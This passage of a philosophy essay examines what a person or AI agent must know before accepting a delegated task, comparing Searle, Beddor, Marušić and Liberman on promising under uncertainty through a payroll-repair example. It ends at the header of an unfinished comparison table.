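# Self-Knowledge of Ability and the Ethics of Accepting Delegated Tasks

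## Accepting a task: the basic ideas

Delegation takes place when one party, the delegator, hands a task to another and relies on it being done. The delegate is the person or AI agent asked to do the task. A delegate accepts a task by giving any reply that lets the delegator count on the result, such as "I promise", "leave it with me" or "yes". People often give such replies without knowing whether they can do the work, and AI agents now do too. A delegate over-commits by accepting a task that she cannot complete as agreed, or is not likely enough to complete.

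The ethical question is what a delegate must know, guarantee or disclose before she accepts a task. On one view, she must know that she will do it. On a second, firm resolve can justify a commitment even when she is likely to fail. On a third, anyone who accepts skilled work vouches for having the skill. On a fourth, she may accept a task she might not complete, as long as she says how likely she is to succeed. All four views draw on the same few ideas about promising and ability.

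### What a "yes" does

A delegator who hears "yes" stops looking for somebody else. She tells others when the work will be ready and may spend money because of it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson built her account of promising on this kind of reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reports that she treats a promise as an invitation to rely, where relying means planning around the promised act as well as expecting it. By accepting, the delegate takes on an obligation from which the delegator can release her.

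Someone can make a promise without using the word "promise". Beddor points out in *Moorean Promises* that a person can promise to water a neighbour's plants just by telling the neighbour that he will water them. Saying the right words is also not enough to make a promise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a sleeper who mumbles a promise to climb the Eiffel Tower has not promised anything.

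A delegator who hears "yes" stops looking for someone else, so a mistaken "yes" loses her time as well as leaving the work undone. If she learns of the failure on Friday, she has lost the week she could have spent finding someone else had she heard "no" on Monday. A mistaken "no" is also harmful, since a delegate who declines work she could have done (over-refusal) makes the delegator search for help she already had.

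Three acts resemble acceptance but differ from it in what the other party may count on. Speech-act theory, the study of what people do in saying things, provides the tools for telling them apart. In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) distinguish an utterance's content from its force. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content but differ in force, since the first is normally a prediction and the second an order.

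Obeying an order differs from accepting a task because an order leaves no room for refusal. Searle and Vanderveken note that one can strictly accept or refuse only what allows for both, which is why English speakers talk of refusing to obey an order and hardly ever of refusing the order itself. A sergeant who sends a private to mend a generator has decided for himself to rely on the private, who has given no assurance by setting off with a toolbox. (Their own use of "accept" is narrower than the one adopted above: in their English one accepts an offer or an invitation and grants a request. Writers on promising also use "acceptance" for something else again, the promisee's willingness to receive the promise. In delegation that willingness is seldom in doubt, since the delegator did the asking.)

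Someone who commits to an outcome, rather than only predicting it, becomes responsible for bringing it about. If a bystander says that a generator will run by noon and it does not, he was wrong. If the mechanic who took the job said so, she was wrong and also failed to do what she had committed to do. Searle and Vanderveken hold, though, that anyone who promises to do something is also committed to the claim that she will do it, even if she never asserts it separately.

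Someone who agrees to try promises only an attempt. Kittle (2021), in *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of 'Able' Relevant to Free Will*, describes Ron, a partly paralysed hospital patient whose arm moves about 10% of the times he tries to move it. Kittle argues that Ron can promise to try to move his arm but cannot promise to move it. In everyday delegation, a delegate who says "I'll see what I can do" may think she has promised an effort, while the delegator thinks he has secured a result.

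### Four sources of doubt

Suppose a couple asks a pianist to play a difficult prelude at their wedding, and he is unsure whether he will manage it. He may doubt his skill, because he has never played the piece without a mistake. He may doubt his will, because a better-paid engagement could tempt him away. He may lack the means, such as a piano in the hall, a free afternoon, or a key to the building. Or he may worry about outside circumstances, such as snow on the road. These failures would all look the same to the couple, because they would hear no music.

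They call for different remedies, though. The pianist can settle a doubt about his will, at least in part, by making up his mind. If he lacks the skill on Monday, deciding to play won't give it to him by Saturday, so he must judge his skill by evidence, chiefly his record. He can ask for the means he needs, and the couple may know more than he does about the piano in the hall. No one controls the weather, and both sides can read the same forecast. In what follows, "competence" means skill alone, the capacity to do tasks of a given kind reliably, so a competent pianist may still be too busy or have no piano to play.

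A pianist may be "able" to play in two senses. Kittle discusses an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in which the concert pianist Grigory Sokolov is able to play a Chopin prelude even when no piano is near, but is able in a stronger sense only when he has one. The weaker sense covers general skill, and the stronger adds the opportunity to use it. Van Inwagen says a promise is defective if the speaker does not believe he is able to keep it, and Kittle notes that it is defective if the speaker lacks this belief in either sense of "able". A pianist who knows that the hall has no piano cannot properly promise to play there, however good he is.

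People also leave out conditions when they say they have a general skill. Kittle follows linguists who read "she can do it" as short for "in view of such-and-such facts, she can do it". Telling stories to friends is poor evidence that someone can speak in public, and skiing down an easy slope is poor evidence that she can slalom. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while heavy metal music plays. If someone asks her to perform in a silent room, her true belief that she can memorise a pack will mislead them both. A delegate who reasons from "I can do this kind of job" to "I can do this job" has to check that the conditions that allowed the earlier successes are present this time.

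Ability also comes in degrees of reliability. Mele (2003), in *Agents' Abilities*, distinguishes a simple ability to do something, an ability to do it intentionally, and a more reliable ability that he associates with promising. Anyone who can throw a die can throw a six, but hardly anyone can do so intentionally. According to Kittle, Mele suggested that an agent who succeeds 98% of the time in normal conditions may still be in no position to promise success, especially if the failures come from inside her, such as a muscle spasm. Few builders or programmers could show that they finish 98% of their jobs on time, and if the rest declined work for that reason, most delegation would stop. Either people who accept ordinary tasks promise less than they appear to, or promising requires less reliability than Mele suggested.

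### Where ability enters a promise

The best-known analysis of promising comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In 1965 Searle, in *What Is a Speech Act?*, set out nine conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a sincere and non-defective promise:

1. Speaker and hearer can communicate normally: they share a language, nobody is joking or acting, and the speaker is not under duress.
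2. The speaker expresses a definite content.
3. That content is a future act of the speaker's own.
4. The hearer would prefer the act done, and the speaker believes so.
5. It is not obvious to both of them that the speaker would do the act anyway.
6. The speaker intends to do it.
7. The speaker intends the utterance to place her under an obligation to do it.
8. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise both of these intentions, by way of the conventional meaning of the words.
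9. The rules of the language make the sentence a correct one to use when conditions 1 to 8 hold.

Searle's nine conditions do not include ability. In discussing condition 6, he says that a sincere promisor believes the act is possible for her, but he adds no separate condition for this because he thinks that intending to do something already entails believing it possible. Ability therefore comes in only through the belief that the act is possible, which is much weaker than the belief that it is likely. The conditions do not require this belief to be true or the promisor to have any evidence for it. To cover insincere promises, Searle changes condition 6 so that the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention, whether or not she has it.

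Twenty years later Searle and Vanderveken classified ability differently. They count promising, accepting and consenting as "commissives", acts by which speakers commit themselves to doing something. In their system, every commissive has the preparatory condition that the speaker is able to do what she commits herself to. A preparatory condition is a state of affairs that must hold if the act is to be free of defect, and they stress that it need not be a state of anyone's mind. The speaker takes the condition for granted in making the promise, so she cannot consistently promise to do something while denying that she can do it.

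The two accounts differ over a delegate who is honestly mistaken. A translator might accept a contract to translate Old Norse, intending to do it but wrongly believing that her Norse is good enough. Her promise can satisfy all nine conditions of 1965. Under the 1985 account it is defective, because she lacks the ability that it presupposes. It is still a promise, since she has committed herself and Searle and Vanderveken distinguish acts that fail altogether from acts that succeed with a defect. Mendoza, in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising*, criticizes the 1965 conditions for the same weakness, arguing that a promise may be both sincere and defective because a sincere intention does not guarantee that the promised act can be done.

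Making a request, like accepting one, presupposes that the person asked is able to do the task. The delegator and the delegate can therefore each rely on the other's assumption without checking it. The publisher supposes that the translator would not have agreed unless she could read the text, while the translator supposes that the publisher would not have asked unless she could do the work.

Searle and Vanderveken's 1985 account leaves open how sure a promisor must be that she will succeed. For assertions, it requires the speaker to have reasons or evidence, and stronger evidence for stronger claims. If a promise also commits the promisor to what she would convey by asserting that she will succeed, it is natural to require evidence from her too. A strict form of that requirement is the knowledge norm of promising, under which one ought not promise to do something unless one knows one will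 do it.

### Why promises bind

Speech-act theory describes what a promise is but leaves much of its moral force unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts explanations of that force into four families. Philosophers devised them to explain the duty to keep a promise, so anything they imply about the promisor's competence at the time of the promise is an extrapolation.

Joseph Raz, David Owens and Seana Shiffrin regard promising as a normative power, an ability to bind oneself directly by saying so. On Owens's version, the promisee gains authority over what the promisor does. An incompetent delegate can presumably exercise that power like anyone else, but the authority she gives the promisee is of little use because she cannot do what she promised.

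Conventionalists trace the duty to keep a promise to a social practice. John Rawls argued that people who have accepted the benefits of a just practice owe it to others, in fairness, to follow its rules. How much a delegate must know about her own skill would then depend on those rules, which might differ between a licensed trade and a favour among friends.

Expectation theorists hold that breaking a promise is wrong because of what it does to the person who counted on it. For T. M. Scanlon, the duty comes from deliberately assuring someone who wanted assurance, and no further loss is required, whereas reliance theorists such as Thomson look for a loss to the promisee. Competence matters most directly on expectation theories, since a delegate who cannot do the work gives false assurance as soon as she says yes. But these theories have trouble with delegates who have bad records. Scanlon himself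 discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one, and it is hard to explain on his view why that promise should bind him.

Margaret Gilbert holds that a promisor and promisee jointly commit to a plan for the promisor to act, and that each must then do what they can to carry it out. The delegate's ability to do the task therefore concerns both parties. If she finds that the task is beyond her, she has reason to say so, and if she needs passwords that the delegator controls, the delegator has reason to supply them.

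### The payroll case

On Monday a firm asks a programmer to repair its payroll system by Friday. She has taken on ten similar jobs and finished six of them on time. She knows her record, but the firm does not. Another contractor is available, and the firm will turn him away if she says yes.

The obvious estimate of her chance of finishing on time is 60%, but ten jobs is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for six successes in ten (Wilson's method) runs from about 31% to 83%. The total also doesn't show why four jobs were late. If clients were slow to give her access to their servers, her skill may be excellent and she should ask for the passwords today. If she got lost in unfamiliar code, the same thing may happen this week. To decide whether to prefer her, the firm also needs to know the other contractor's chance of finishing on time. If hers is 60%, she is the better choice if his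 is 40%, but not if it is 90%.

In a variant of the case, the firm makes the same request of an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that can read, change and run code with little supervision. The agent too has finished six of ten similar jobs in time, and the firm will again turn the contractor away if the answer is "yes". Doubts about skill, means and outside circumstances apply with little change. Doubts about will are harder to apply, and it is disputed whether the agent's "yes" is a promise.

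## The view that one should commit only to what one knows one will do

It sounds absurd to say "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will." Yet the statement is not contradictory and could be true, since people do make promises without knowing whether they will keep them. In the journal *Ethics*, the philosopher Bob Beddor (2025) explains the absurdity by the knowledge norm of promising, the rule that one should promise only what one knows one will do. The rule is demanding for people who accept delegated tasks, because someone who thinks she will probably finish a job does not yet know that she will.

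### Promises that sound absurd

Beddor gives several similar sentences. "I'll water your plants, but I might not do so" sounds just as bad, even without the word "promise". In another example, the speaker promises to be at the theatre at seven while wondering whether he will be able to get there by then. His doubt is about what he can do, as doubts about delegated work usually are.

Speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese find such sentences equally odd in their own languages, which belong to four language families. Beddor credits four people with the examples and judgements, so his evidence comes from a few informants rather than a survey. Even so, the range of languages makes it unlikely that the absurdity is peculiar to the English verb.

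Assertions behave in the same way. "You have a dog, but I don't know whether you have a dog" is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed, which is why Beddor calls the neighbour's promise "Moorean". Moore thought that anyone who asserts something implies that she knows it. Timothy Williamson later turned this thought into a rule, the knowledge norm of assertion, which says that one ought to assert only what one knows. Anyone who asserts the sentence about the dog breaks this rule. If she knows that you have a dog, the second half is false, so she cannot know it. If she does not know that you have a dog, she should not assert the first half.

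### From asserting to promising

"I promise that I'll come to your recital" makes at least as strong a claim as "I'll come to your recital". Beddor generalises from this comparison to a principle that links the two acts, and derives the knowledge norm of promising from it:

1. Anyone who is in a position to promise to do something is in a position to assert that she will do it.
2. Anyone who is in a position to assert something is in a position to know it.
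3. So anyone who is in a position to promise to do something is in a position to know that she will do it.

He puts more weight on how well the norm explains the neighbour's sentence. She breaks a norm whether or not she knows that she will walk the dog. If she knows, then "I don't know whether I will" is false and she has broken the norm of assertion. If she doesn't know, she has broken the norm of promising.

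Beddor thinks that a promise is itself a kind of assertion, which would explain why the two rules are parallel. A neighbour who has promised to walk the dog cannot protest later that she never said she would walk it. Searle and Vanderveken hold the weaker view that her promise only commits her to the claim that she will walk it. The main argument does not depend on Beddor's stronger view.

The promisor needs the knowledge only at the moment she promises. Beddor sees nothing wrong with someone promising to attend a recital she had no plan to attend a second earlier, as long as she knows, once she has spoken, that she will go. Making up her mind can give a promisor this knowledge if she lacked it only because she was undecided, but not if she lacked it because she doubted her skill.

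### What people accept as a reason not to promise

In February 1973 the North Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise faster mine clearing. Kissinger answered, "I can't promise what I don't know." Beddor pairs this with a piece of fan fiction in which a soldier refuses to promise his sweetheart that he will come home. The soldier says there is a chance he might not be able to keep the promise, not that he will probably fail. If promising required only high confidence, a mere chance of failure would be a poor reason to refuse. A negotiator has other motives for avoiding a deadline, but Kissinger's answer could serve as an excuse only because people generally accept ignorance as a good one.

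The question "How do you know?" also supports this view. If the soldier does promise to be home by Christmas and she asks how he knows he will be, he can hardly reply that he never said he knew, and only promised. But a professor who orders a student to hand in his paper by five can fairly give that kind of reply: she never said she knew he would, and only told him to do it. Berislav Marušić, who thinks that a smoker may promise to quit against the odds, objects that the question would be odd if someone had just promised his wife to run twice a week. Beddor replies that it is odd there because the answer is obvious: he will run if he tries, and he is going to try. If he had just sprained an ankle, the question would make sense.

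One can also read "How do you know?" as a request for grounds, which a speaker can give without having knowledge. This reading fits with Graham (2023). *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* argues that the social rule people enforce on assertions requires neither knowledge nor truth. But the reading doesn't explain why "I didn't say I knew, I only promised" is such a bad reply.

Beddor also describes a lottery in which the person whose name is drawn from a hat must die. He holds that a contestant who tells his family "I promise I won't win" has promised too much, however many names are in the hat. One could object that the promise is defective for a different reason, since nobody controls the draw. But if Beddor is right, no probability of success short of certainty is enough on its own to justify a promise. Mele's agent who succeeds 98% of the time would need some further reason to think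 that this attempt will not fail.

The last argument for the view is that a promise invites the other person to rely on it, and according to several epistemologists one may rely only on what one knows. A parent who lets a child play beside a dog without knowing whether it bites is negligent, even if the dog turns out to be gentle. Hearers usually cannot get knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, so a promisor who does not know that she will act usually cannot give the promisee the knowledge he needs to rely on her. Beddor grants that the premise about reliance is controversial, and some cases of delegation count against it. A firm that hires a contractor with a 90% chance of finishing, and keeps some money back in case he fails, can sensibly rely on him without knowing that he will finish.

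### Why an intention is not enough

Many philosophers connect promising with intending, as Searle did in his sixth condition. If a promise required only an intention, a delegate could meet the requirement by making up her mind. Beddor tests whether an intention is enough with an example of two co-authors, one of whom asks when the other will finish her revisions. She can reasonably answer, "I intend to finish by Friday, but I don't know whether I'll manage." But "I promise to finish by Friday, but I don't know whether I'll manage" is as absurd as the neighbour's offer to walk the dog. Promising therefore rules out a doubt about success that intending allows.

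A defender of the intention view might reply that one should intend to do only what one knows one will do, but this would wrongly imply that the co-author's first answer is absurd too. It would also bring back the knowledge norm, since promising would require intention, which would require knowledge. Beddor makes a similar argument about belief. "I believe I'll finish by Friday, but I don't know if I will" sounds fine, so a rule that promisors must believe they will act is too weak to explain the absurdity.

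He also considers a rule that promisors must act as if they know they will keep their promises. This explains why nobody should admit ignorance while promising, but not the soldier's refusal, because the soldier could still act as if he knew he would return.

The knowledge norm of assertion is easier to attack. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that assertion requires no more than belief does, and that belief requires only fairly low confidence. If they are right, the step from asserting to promising still works, but it shows only that a promisor must be in a position to believe that she will act. Beddor could still defend the knowledge norm of promising as the best explanation of the soldier's refusal and the co-author's two answers, but he could no longer derive it from a rule for assertion.

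Survey evidence also counts against the rule for assertion. In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, Kneer (2021) presented cases to 1,091 people. In each country, at least three in four of those asked about a justified but false belief thought it appropriate to assert it. Defenders of the knowledge norm answer that people confuse breaking a rule blamelessly with following it, and Beddor cites experiments by John Turri in which people often made this mistake. This makes Kneer's figures less decisive. The figures also concern only assertions, and people may hold promisors to a stricter standard.

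### Does the norm ask too much?

One objection to this view is that nobody can know the future, so the view would rule out most promises. Beddor rejects this scepticism, since people ordinarily take themselves to know that the sun will rise tomorrow. He illustrates how such knowledge is possible with a theory on which knowledge is justified belief that is "safe", meaning true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it on the same basis. A belief about next May's graduation can pass that test.

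The reply is harder to reconcile with the lottery case. Beddor allows that a guest can know she will attend the graduation, but denies that someone holding a ticket with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of winning can know it will lose. Yet the guest's chance of falling ill that day is surely higher than one in ten thousand. A defender has to say that the situations in which she falls ill are remote and those in which the ticket wins are close, even though the illness is more likely. This makes it hard for a delegate to tell when an ordinary risk of failure rules out knowledge.

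A promisor may fail through no fault of her own, as when she promises to attend a recital and fully intends to go, but kidnappers seize her on the way. Nobody can know something false, so she never knew that she would attend, and her promise broke the norm. Beddor compares her to a driver who slightly exceeds the speed limit because his speedometer failed without warning. The driver broke the traffic rules but is not to blame, because he reasonably believed that he was obeying them.

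Suppose that she escapes, and misses the recital because she stops to help an injured motorist. It now seems wrong to call her merely excused, since stopping was what she ought to have done. Beddor answers that the norm is conversational and epistemic. It specifies what a speaker must know to be entitled to promise, and violating the norm is not necessarily morally wrong.

The delayed flight is a closer match to delegated work. Jesse's plane is due at five, his mother wants to know when to expect him, and he has just read that the airline's flights are often late. Liberman (2019), in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, holds that doubts about outside circumstances, unlike doubts about one's own resolve, need not make a promise impermissible. On her view, Jesse may promise to arrive by five if his mother understands the risk. Beddor accepts that intuitions differ, but thinks Jesse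 may not promise this and should promise something smaller, such as taking a flight that is scheduled to land at five.

They also disagree about frankness. In Liberman's example, a farmer promises his daughter the farm although the government may seize the land for a road. If she has not heard about the road, he must tell her, or his promise would deceive her. But "I promise you the farm, though I might not be able to give it to you" has the form that Beddor finds absurd. Beddor could reply that the farmer is making a conditional promise, to hand over the farm unless the government takes it. The daughter would probably accept either description, which suggests that in such cases Liberman and Beddor differ more about what the farmer has promised than about what he should tell her.

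For readers who find the norm too strict, Beddor offers two weaker versions. The table compares all three.

| Version | What the promisor needs | The kidnapped promisor | The delayed flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm | To know that she will do it | Breaks the norm, blamelessly | Jesse may not promise |
| Reasonable-belief version | To believe reasonably that she knows she will do it | Complies | Jesse may not promise, since he knows about the delays |
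| Unless-excused version | To know that she will do it unless something excuses her | Complies | Jesse may promise, if a delay is a valid excuse |

Beddor is neutral between the knowledge norm and the reasonable-belief version. He finds the unless-excused version too weak, because he thinks Jesse's promise still sounds wrong when Jesse adds that the flight may well be late.

The unless-excused version has a further problem when the doubt is about skill. People commonly treat impossibility as an excuse for breaking a promise. If inability were always an excuse, a man who knew no Norse could promise to translate a saga, confident that he would either translate it or be excused. The version therefore needs a rule about which excuses count, and the rule should exclude any inability the promisor could have foreseen.

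### From a rule of speech to a moral duty

A promise that breaks the norm is still a promise. Beddor compares it to an assertion, which a speaker can make without knowing that it is true. The translator with poor Norse should not have made her promise, but she still owes the publisher a translation and cannot use her own ignorance as a reason to drop the job.

Although the norm is not a moral one, Beddor uses it to explain a moral duty. Hearers may generally expect speakers to follow the rules of the speech acts they perform. A promisee may therefore expect the promisor to know that she will act, and since nobody can know a falsehood, he may expect her to act. If she doesn't, she has misled him, and people have a defeasible obligation not to mislead others voluntarily. The wrong is worse if she knew he would rely on her. Someone who mentions in passing that he will umpire Saturday's game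 and then stays home has done less wrong than someone who promised to be there.

This argument explains why a promisor ought to do what she said she would, but it does not yet give her a moral duty to find out whether she is competent. Knowing that one will repair a payroll system normally involves knowing that one has the skill, so the norm does require such knowledge of anyone who promises to do it. But a delegate can also obey the norm by promising nothing, however many people she leaves without help. A duty to investigate her own ability has to come from something else, such as a job that obliges her to take on work or the delegator's urgent need.

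The moral duty also needs its own standard of care, because a delegate may be blamelessly wrong about her skill. Liberman's standard is that a promise is morally permissible only if the promisor blamelessly believes she will be able to carry it out. A teacher should not promise 100 students that she will grade all their papers in a day. She may promise this to ten students, and the promise is still permissible if bad news later leaves her unable to concentrate. Liberman does not require perfect self-knowledge, but she asks for more care as the stakes rise. She also does not excuse political candidates who keep an inflated view of themselves despite contrary evidence, since they could learn about the bias and correct for it.

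Anna Brinkerhoff sets a similar standard in *The Promising Puzzle* (2021). She holds that one should promise only when the evidence supports believing that one will follow through, and that the evidence can support this even when one has failed before. Like Liberman, she explains what is morally wrong with careless promises without requiring people to know that they will keep their promises.

Greenberg, in *There is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, argues that assertion needs no special rule, because assertions are actions and the ordinary norms on action explain why some of them are wrong. If the same holds for promises, what a delegate must know before she accepts a task depends on how the delegator would be affected if she were wrong. A programmer would then need better grounds for promising to fix a payroll than for promising to fix a friend's website.

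### The verdict on the payroll case

The programmer knows that she has finished six of ten similar jobs on time. On Monday she does not know that she will repair the payroll system by Friday, so under the knowledge norm she ought not promise to. This holds even if she finishes on Thursday. If she believed she would succeed because of her record, her belief could easily have been false, and on the theory that knowledge must be safe, such a belief is not knowledge even if it turns out to be true by luck.

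The reasonable-belief version gives the same answer, since someone who remembers four late jobs in ten cannot reasonably think she knows. It would be more permissive for a programmer who had finished all ten on time, although that record is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72% (the lower end of a 95% interval by Wilson's method). Under the unless-excused version, whether she may promise depends on why the jobs were late. If all four clients were slow to give her access to their servers, she might know that she will finish unless this client is slow too, in which case she may promise. She may not promise if the jobs were late because she got lost in unfamiliar code.

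The coding agent's "yes" may have to meet the same standard even if it is not a promise. If the agent asserts that it will finish by Friday, the norm of assertion requires it to know that it will.

The programmer can still tell the firm that she intends to finish by Friday but doesn't know whether she will. She can also promise something she knows she will do, such as starting today. The norm doesn't depend on how she compares with anyone else, so neither she nor the other contractor may promise the firm a working payroll by Friday, even if she is more likely to finish. The firm can hire her anyway, but it will have to plan without the assurance it asked for.

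## The view that resolve can justify committing against the odds

Under the knowledge norm, the programmer may not promise a working payroll by Friday, however determined she is to finish. Berislav Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, defends the more permissive view that people may promise to do things they are quite likely to fail at, and may believe they will succeed, as long as success is up to them. In his main examples, quitting smoking and staying married, the person promising doubts her resolve rather than her ability.

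### Three claims that conflict

Suppose a smoker promises his wife that he will quit. He has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers tried several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good. He has no record of his own to go by and no special incentive, such as a baby on the way, and his willpower is about average. Marušić uses cases like this to show that three plausible claims conflict:

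1. A promise is sincere only if the promisor believes that she will keep it.
2. One should not believe something if one has evidence that it is likely to be false.
3. People may sincerely promise to do difficult things, such as quitting smoking, even when they have evidence that they are likely to fail.

A smoker who promises to quit against the odds either believes that he will, which goes against the evidence, or doesn't believe it, which makes his promise insincere. He could avoid both faults by promising nothing, but if he has to do that, nobody in his position can properly promise to quit. The same problem arises for a couple who promise at their wedding to stay together for life although they know the divorce rates. Their photographer has all the evidence they have, and he should not believe that they will stay together.

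Marušić uses "likely" loosely. He thinks that if a train has a 66% chance of being on time, believing outright that it will be on time goes against the evidence. A promise can therefore go against the evidence even when success is more probable than failure. The programmer, who has finished 60% of her jobs on time, is in that position.

Searle's 1965 conditions do not require a promisor to believe she will do the act. Marušić defends this further requirement, as Beddor does, by comparing promises with assertions. Anyone who sincerely says "I'll quit" believes she will, so anyone who sincerely promises to quit must believe it too. He doesn't think partial confidence is enough. A bride who gives her marriage a 66% chance of lasting cannot sincerely promise on that basis to stay for life, just as she could not sincerely tell a friend that a train will be on time if she gave that the same odds.

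Many people respond that the smoker should promise only to try. Marušić replies that trying is as hard as quitting if it means refusing every cigarette, however strong the craving, and that the smoker has promised almost nothing if he remains free to smoke whenever he really wants to. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Marušić adds that a promise to "try to be faithful" rings hollow because it suggests that something might prevent the speaker from being faithful. A traveller whose train may be late, however, can reasonably promise to try to arrive by two, and Jason D'Cruz and Justin Kalef defend such promises more generally in *Promising to Try*.

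### Deciding and predicting

Marušić makes an exception to the rule that belief must follow the evidence, but only for beliefs about our own future actions that are up to us. *Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić, 2013) claims about promises that when an action is up to us, our practical reasons for it partly determine whether we may rationally believe that we will do it. A practical reason counts in favour of an action, as a smoker's health counts in favour of quitting, but it need not make the action more probable.

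His argument starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation about how people think about their own plans. A woman who wonders whether she will go to the park this afternoon considers whether she wants to go and whether she has something better to do. She does not reason that today is Wednesday and that she always goes on Wednesdays. A detective following her would use her habits to predict whether she will go, but she answers the same question by deciding.

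Someone who has decided to go somewhere plans on going and tells people that she will. Marušić thinks that if she does this but believes she will probably stay at home, she has not really settled what she will do. A serious decision to go therefore comes with the belief that she will go. Since she reached that belief by considering her reasons for going, he holds that we should judge it by how good those reasons are. On his view, a smoker with excellent reasons to quit may decide to quit, and may then believe that he will.

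The smoker's belief differs from wishful thinking because he can make it true by not smoking. Someone who believes that his lottery ticket will win because he needs the money also believes something for a practical reason, but he can do nothing to make the ticket win. Marušić borrows the philosopher David Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. Practical reasons can support only the second attitude, so they cannot justify a belief in God, because no believer can make God exist.

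The smoker must still take account of the statistics. In the interview with Marshall, Marušić explains how with the example of a marathon that assigns places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running the race. A bookmaker would multiply these and give her a 64% chance of running, but the runner should treat them differently. She can make her decision to run conditional on getting a place, but she cannot sensibly make it conditional on her running. She should use her 20% risk of giving up to judge how hard the training will be and whether the race is worth it. In Oxford University Press' *A crisis of commitment*, which summarizes the argument of his book *Evidence and Agency*, Marušić says that people who expect temptation should make choices that help them avoid it.

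A smoker who refuses to promise his wife that he will quit illustrates the case for the view. He has read the statistics and concluded that he will probably fail. Yet his success depends only on his own choices, and he is predicting those choices as he would the weather. Marušić thinks this resembles what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, the denial of one's own freedom.

### What it means for something to be up to the promisor

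On Marušić's definition, something is up to a person if and only if, in every relevant possible situation in which she fails to do it, she fails because she stops trying. The smoker can fail only by lighting a cigarette. An applicant to Yale Law School may work as hard as she can and still lose out to stronger candidates, so getting in is not up to her. Marušić also mentions the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a man trying to make ten carbon copies at once. The man may press as hard as he can and still leave no mark on the bottom sheet. Marušić says he cannot sincerely promise to make ten copies in one attempt.

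Marušić associates Velleman with a rival account, on which something is up to a person only if deciding to do it gives her adequate evidence that she will. Quitting is then not up to the smoker, because he will probably smoke again even if he decides to quit. Marušić objects that people can have a duty to be faithful or truthful even under strong temptation. If people have duties only to do what is up to them, then resisting temptation can be up to them even when they are likely to give in.

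Marušić's definition depends heavily on the word "relevant". A husband who never stops trying to stay with his wife for life may still fail because she leaves him. Marušić replies that both parties set that possibility aside at a wedding. He compares this to telling a friend that the choice of café is "up to you", which rules out vetoing it later. Without some such qualification, almost nothing would be up to anyone, since an earthquake could interrupt most plans.

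But a delegate could abuse the qualification. If the programmer may set aside every situation in which the code proves too hard for her, then finishing on time is up to her by stipulation. Marušić's examples suggest a limit, because in each of them both parties understand which possibilities they are ignoring. The firm has not agreed to ignore the possibility that the programmer is incompetent, and her competence is a large part of what it wants assurance about.

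### Objections to promising against the evidence

In *The Promising Puzzle*, Brinkerhoff holds that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic. By her standard, a smoker may promise to quit only if he has evidence about himself that outweighs the statistics, such as having just left a job where everyone smoked. Without such evidence, he would be irresponsible to promise, since his wife may rely on something he has no good grounds to expect.

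Marušić stipulates that his smoker has no such evidence, so the two philosophers do disagree about the case. In the interview with Marshall, Marušić replies that anyone who requires such evidence misjudges the strength of people's reasons, since it can be tremendously important to do something even when one can't predict that one will manage it. In the Oxford University Press piece, he adds that people seldom gather evidence about their chances before committing themselves, so the requirement would rule out many ordinary commitments.

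These answers defend the smoker's decision better than they defend his promise. He could decide to quit and throw away his cigarettes without assuring his wife of anything. Marušić replies that someone who trusts a promisor takes him at his word instead of calculating the odds, though she should consider whether he is trustworthy. This is plausible if the wife knows as much as he does about his chances, but much less so if he has hidden several failed attempts from her. The point about ordinary commitments is also weaker for delegated work, because a contractor usually has a track record to consult.

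Beddor accepts that the smoker has a good reason to promise, since the promise gives him an extra incentive to quit, but denies that this reason keeps the promise from being defective. If someone offered you a million dollars to assert that it will rain tomorrow, you would have a good reason to do so, but you would still be asserting something you did not know. Similarly, "I promise to quit smoking, but I might not quit" is absurd however good the reasons for quitting are.

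Marušić could reply that the two cases differ in the way that matters to him. The smoker's health is a reason to quit, and he makes his words true by acting on it, whereas the money is a reason to say that it will rain but does nothing to make it rain. This answers the comparison well, but Marušić has more trouble explaining why it is absurd to say "I promise to quit, but I don't know whether I will". His belief requirement explains why "I've decided to quit smoking, but it is likely that I'll fail" shows a lack of seriousness, as he agrees it does. It doesn't explain what is wrong with the first sentence, because he concedes that the smoker doesn't know whether he will quit. He compares the smoker to someone who does a long calculation correctly but no longer knows the answer once she gets evidence that she probably made a mistake.

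On Marušić's view, the smoker believes that he will quit, does not know it, and cannot comfortably tell his wife so. Marušić might say that a promisor who starts discussing what he knows has gone back to predicting. Beddor's norm explains the sentence more simply. But the two nearly agree on what the smoker should do, because Beddor allows that people sometimes have a compelling reason to break the norm.

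Liberman's disagreement with Marušić is more practical, since she rejects promises made despite serious doubts about one's own resolve. In a second version of her farm example, from *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, the farmer's friends think farming is men's work, and he suspects that their jeers will make him give the farm to his son instead of the daughter he promised it to. Liberman argues that his worry is a sign that he is not committed enough or, if he is fully committed, that he has an unrealistic view of himself.

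Marušić would agree that the farmer should not promise while believing that he will give in, but would deny that the farmer has to believe this. The farmer can take the jeers as a measure of how hard it will be to keep his word, and decide to keep it anyway. Whether this is realistic depends on whether a decision can properly change what he believes about himself when it barely changes the odds.

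Liberman and Marušić also disagree about high stakes. Liberman treats them as a reason for more care, while Marušić holds that an action's importance adds to the reasons for doing it, and so can help justify believing that one will do it. Liberman's position seems better suited to delegated work, where the delegator suffers much of the harm if the delegate's resolve fails. The table compares their positions, applying Marušić's definition to skill.

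| Why the promisor may fail | Marušić | Liberman |
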